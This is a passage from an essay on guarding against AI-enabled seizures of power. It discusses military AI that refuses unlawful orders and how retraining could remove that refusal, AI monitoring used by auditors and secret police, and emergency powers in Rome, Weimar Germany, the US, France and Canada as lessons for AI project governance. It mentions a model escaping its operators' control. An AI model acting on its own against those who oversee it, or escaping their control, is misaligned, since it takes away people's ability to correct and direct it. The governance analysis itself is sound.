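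Rival AI systems could oppose the leader's own. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers avoids dependence on a single model that could be compromised. It won't help much if none of the suppliers' systems intervene in a crisis, or if the head of state can lawfully order every supplier to retrain its systems.

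The last possibility is AI that refuses unlawful orders, as reluctant soldiers do now. It could also be harder to win over than soldiers are. Soldiers join a coup partly because they expect their comrades to join, so a general can sway them by claiming on the radio to have the army's support. That claim would not sway a system that refused whatever others did.

It has three weaknesses:

- An AI system has less context than a person and is easier to fool. A leader could feed it false reports that the opposition had started the violence.
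- A would-be autocrat often proceeds by legal steps, such as filling the courts with loyalists or passing a new election law. In Venezuela this took years. Software that follows the law would carry out each step and then follow the new laws.
- Whoever can retrain the system can remove the refusal.

The third weakness seems the most serious, and it is the one that shared control can address. If one party can alter the weights or the rules that a military system follows, the refusal depends on that party's good intentions. Shared control gives the refusal a chance of lasting by preventing any party from making those changes alone.

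### AI on the other parties' side

AI could also strengthen the other parties. It could read all of a consortium's logs and flag a missing week, work that would otherwise take hundreds of inspectors. It could also compare many small breaches over several years, which the partners in the example above failed to do.

Software could also make it safer for officials to coordinate resistance. In Singh's account, officers go along with an unpopular coup because it is dangerous to ask a colleague what he thinks. Ten officials might each submit a sealed promise to resist, which the system would open only once seven had arrived. If fewer than seven arrived, nobody would learn who had been willing. This requires fairly ordinary cryptography and officials who trust it, but no advanced AI.

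But leaders would use the same tools. AI that reads logs for a partner can also read messages for a secret police force, and it could find the seven officials before they found one another. Which side gains more depends largely on who has the better models, and a partner whose monitoring software runs on the leader's own model gains little. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors will generally have weaker AI than the company they are checking, so they want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies.

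### Safeguards adopted early

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power. They reply, among other things, that safeguards may deter some leaders from trying.

Another argument is that leaders have good reason to accept strong protections early, before they know who will come out ahead, because the next person to seize control might be a rival. Some leaders have limited themselves for the sake of precedent. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and most presidents followed him until the Constitution set a two-term limit.

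Leaders accept succession rules when rivals are strong, and the rules can then outlast that moment. Meng's data give this some support. Wescott reports that dictators who adopt such rules usually do so within their first year in office, and that later leaders typically don't revoke them. In AI, this would favour agreeing on rules while several companies are similarly advanced and governments still depend on them, because a leader already years ahead would have little reason to sign.

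It would be unwise to rely heavily on this, because Meng also shows that many constitutions did nothing. A safeguard that exists only on paper would probably deter nobody. Safeguards that nobody can remove alone, such as contract terms that the software itself enforces, seem worth the most effort.

### Do emergency powers come back?

Some decisions about AI may have to be made in hours, for example if a model escapes its operators' control or a rival launches a cyberattack. A committee that needs six of its nine members can't always meet in time, so nearly every arrangement will let somebody act before the group meets. Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny in a crisis, and warn that a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI systems quickly with minimal oversight. Whether the power returns to the group afterwards depends largely on who can end the emergency.

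In the Roman Republic, a dictator appointed in a crisis could serve for at most six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office. In 82 BC Sulla took it without a time limit, after legions loyal to him had captured Rome. Caesar later held it for life. The six-month limit worked only while soldiers answered to the Republic rather than to their general. Davidson has a similar fear about machines.

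Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president rule by emergency decree, but parliament could cancel his decrees. When it did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued the measures again. The decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

An American national emergency expires after a year, but the president can renew it alone. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress once had the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

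States of emergency have ended more cleanly where someone other than the leader had to agree to continue them. France's parliament extended the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times before it ended in November 2017, although a new law made some of the powers permanent. In February 2022 Canada's government used its Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked the capital and border crossings. The act requires Parliament's approval and a public inquiry afterwards. The government gave up the powers after nine days, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not been justified in using them.

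The famous states of emergency tend to be the ones that went badly, and many others end and are forgotten. The best statistical evidence I would add is Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), which covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Part of this is surely due to the crisis itself, since wars and riots damage democracies whatever powers the government uses.

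For an AI project, these cases suggest letting one party act alone in an emergency for perhaps three days, after which its authority lapses unless the other parties vote to extend it. During the emergency, no one should be able to change the list of approvers, retrain the model or copy its weights. Otherwise a leader could use the three days to build a loyalty into the model that lasts long after the emergency.

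A real attack might last longer than three days and cut the parties off from one another, so the emergency authority would lapse when the project most needed it. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on responses to a few likely emergencies, so that the person in charge would be carrying out a plan the group had already approved. They can't plan for every crisis, though, and a leader who wanted sole control would have an incentive to claim that the existing plans didn't cover the current one.
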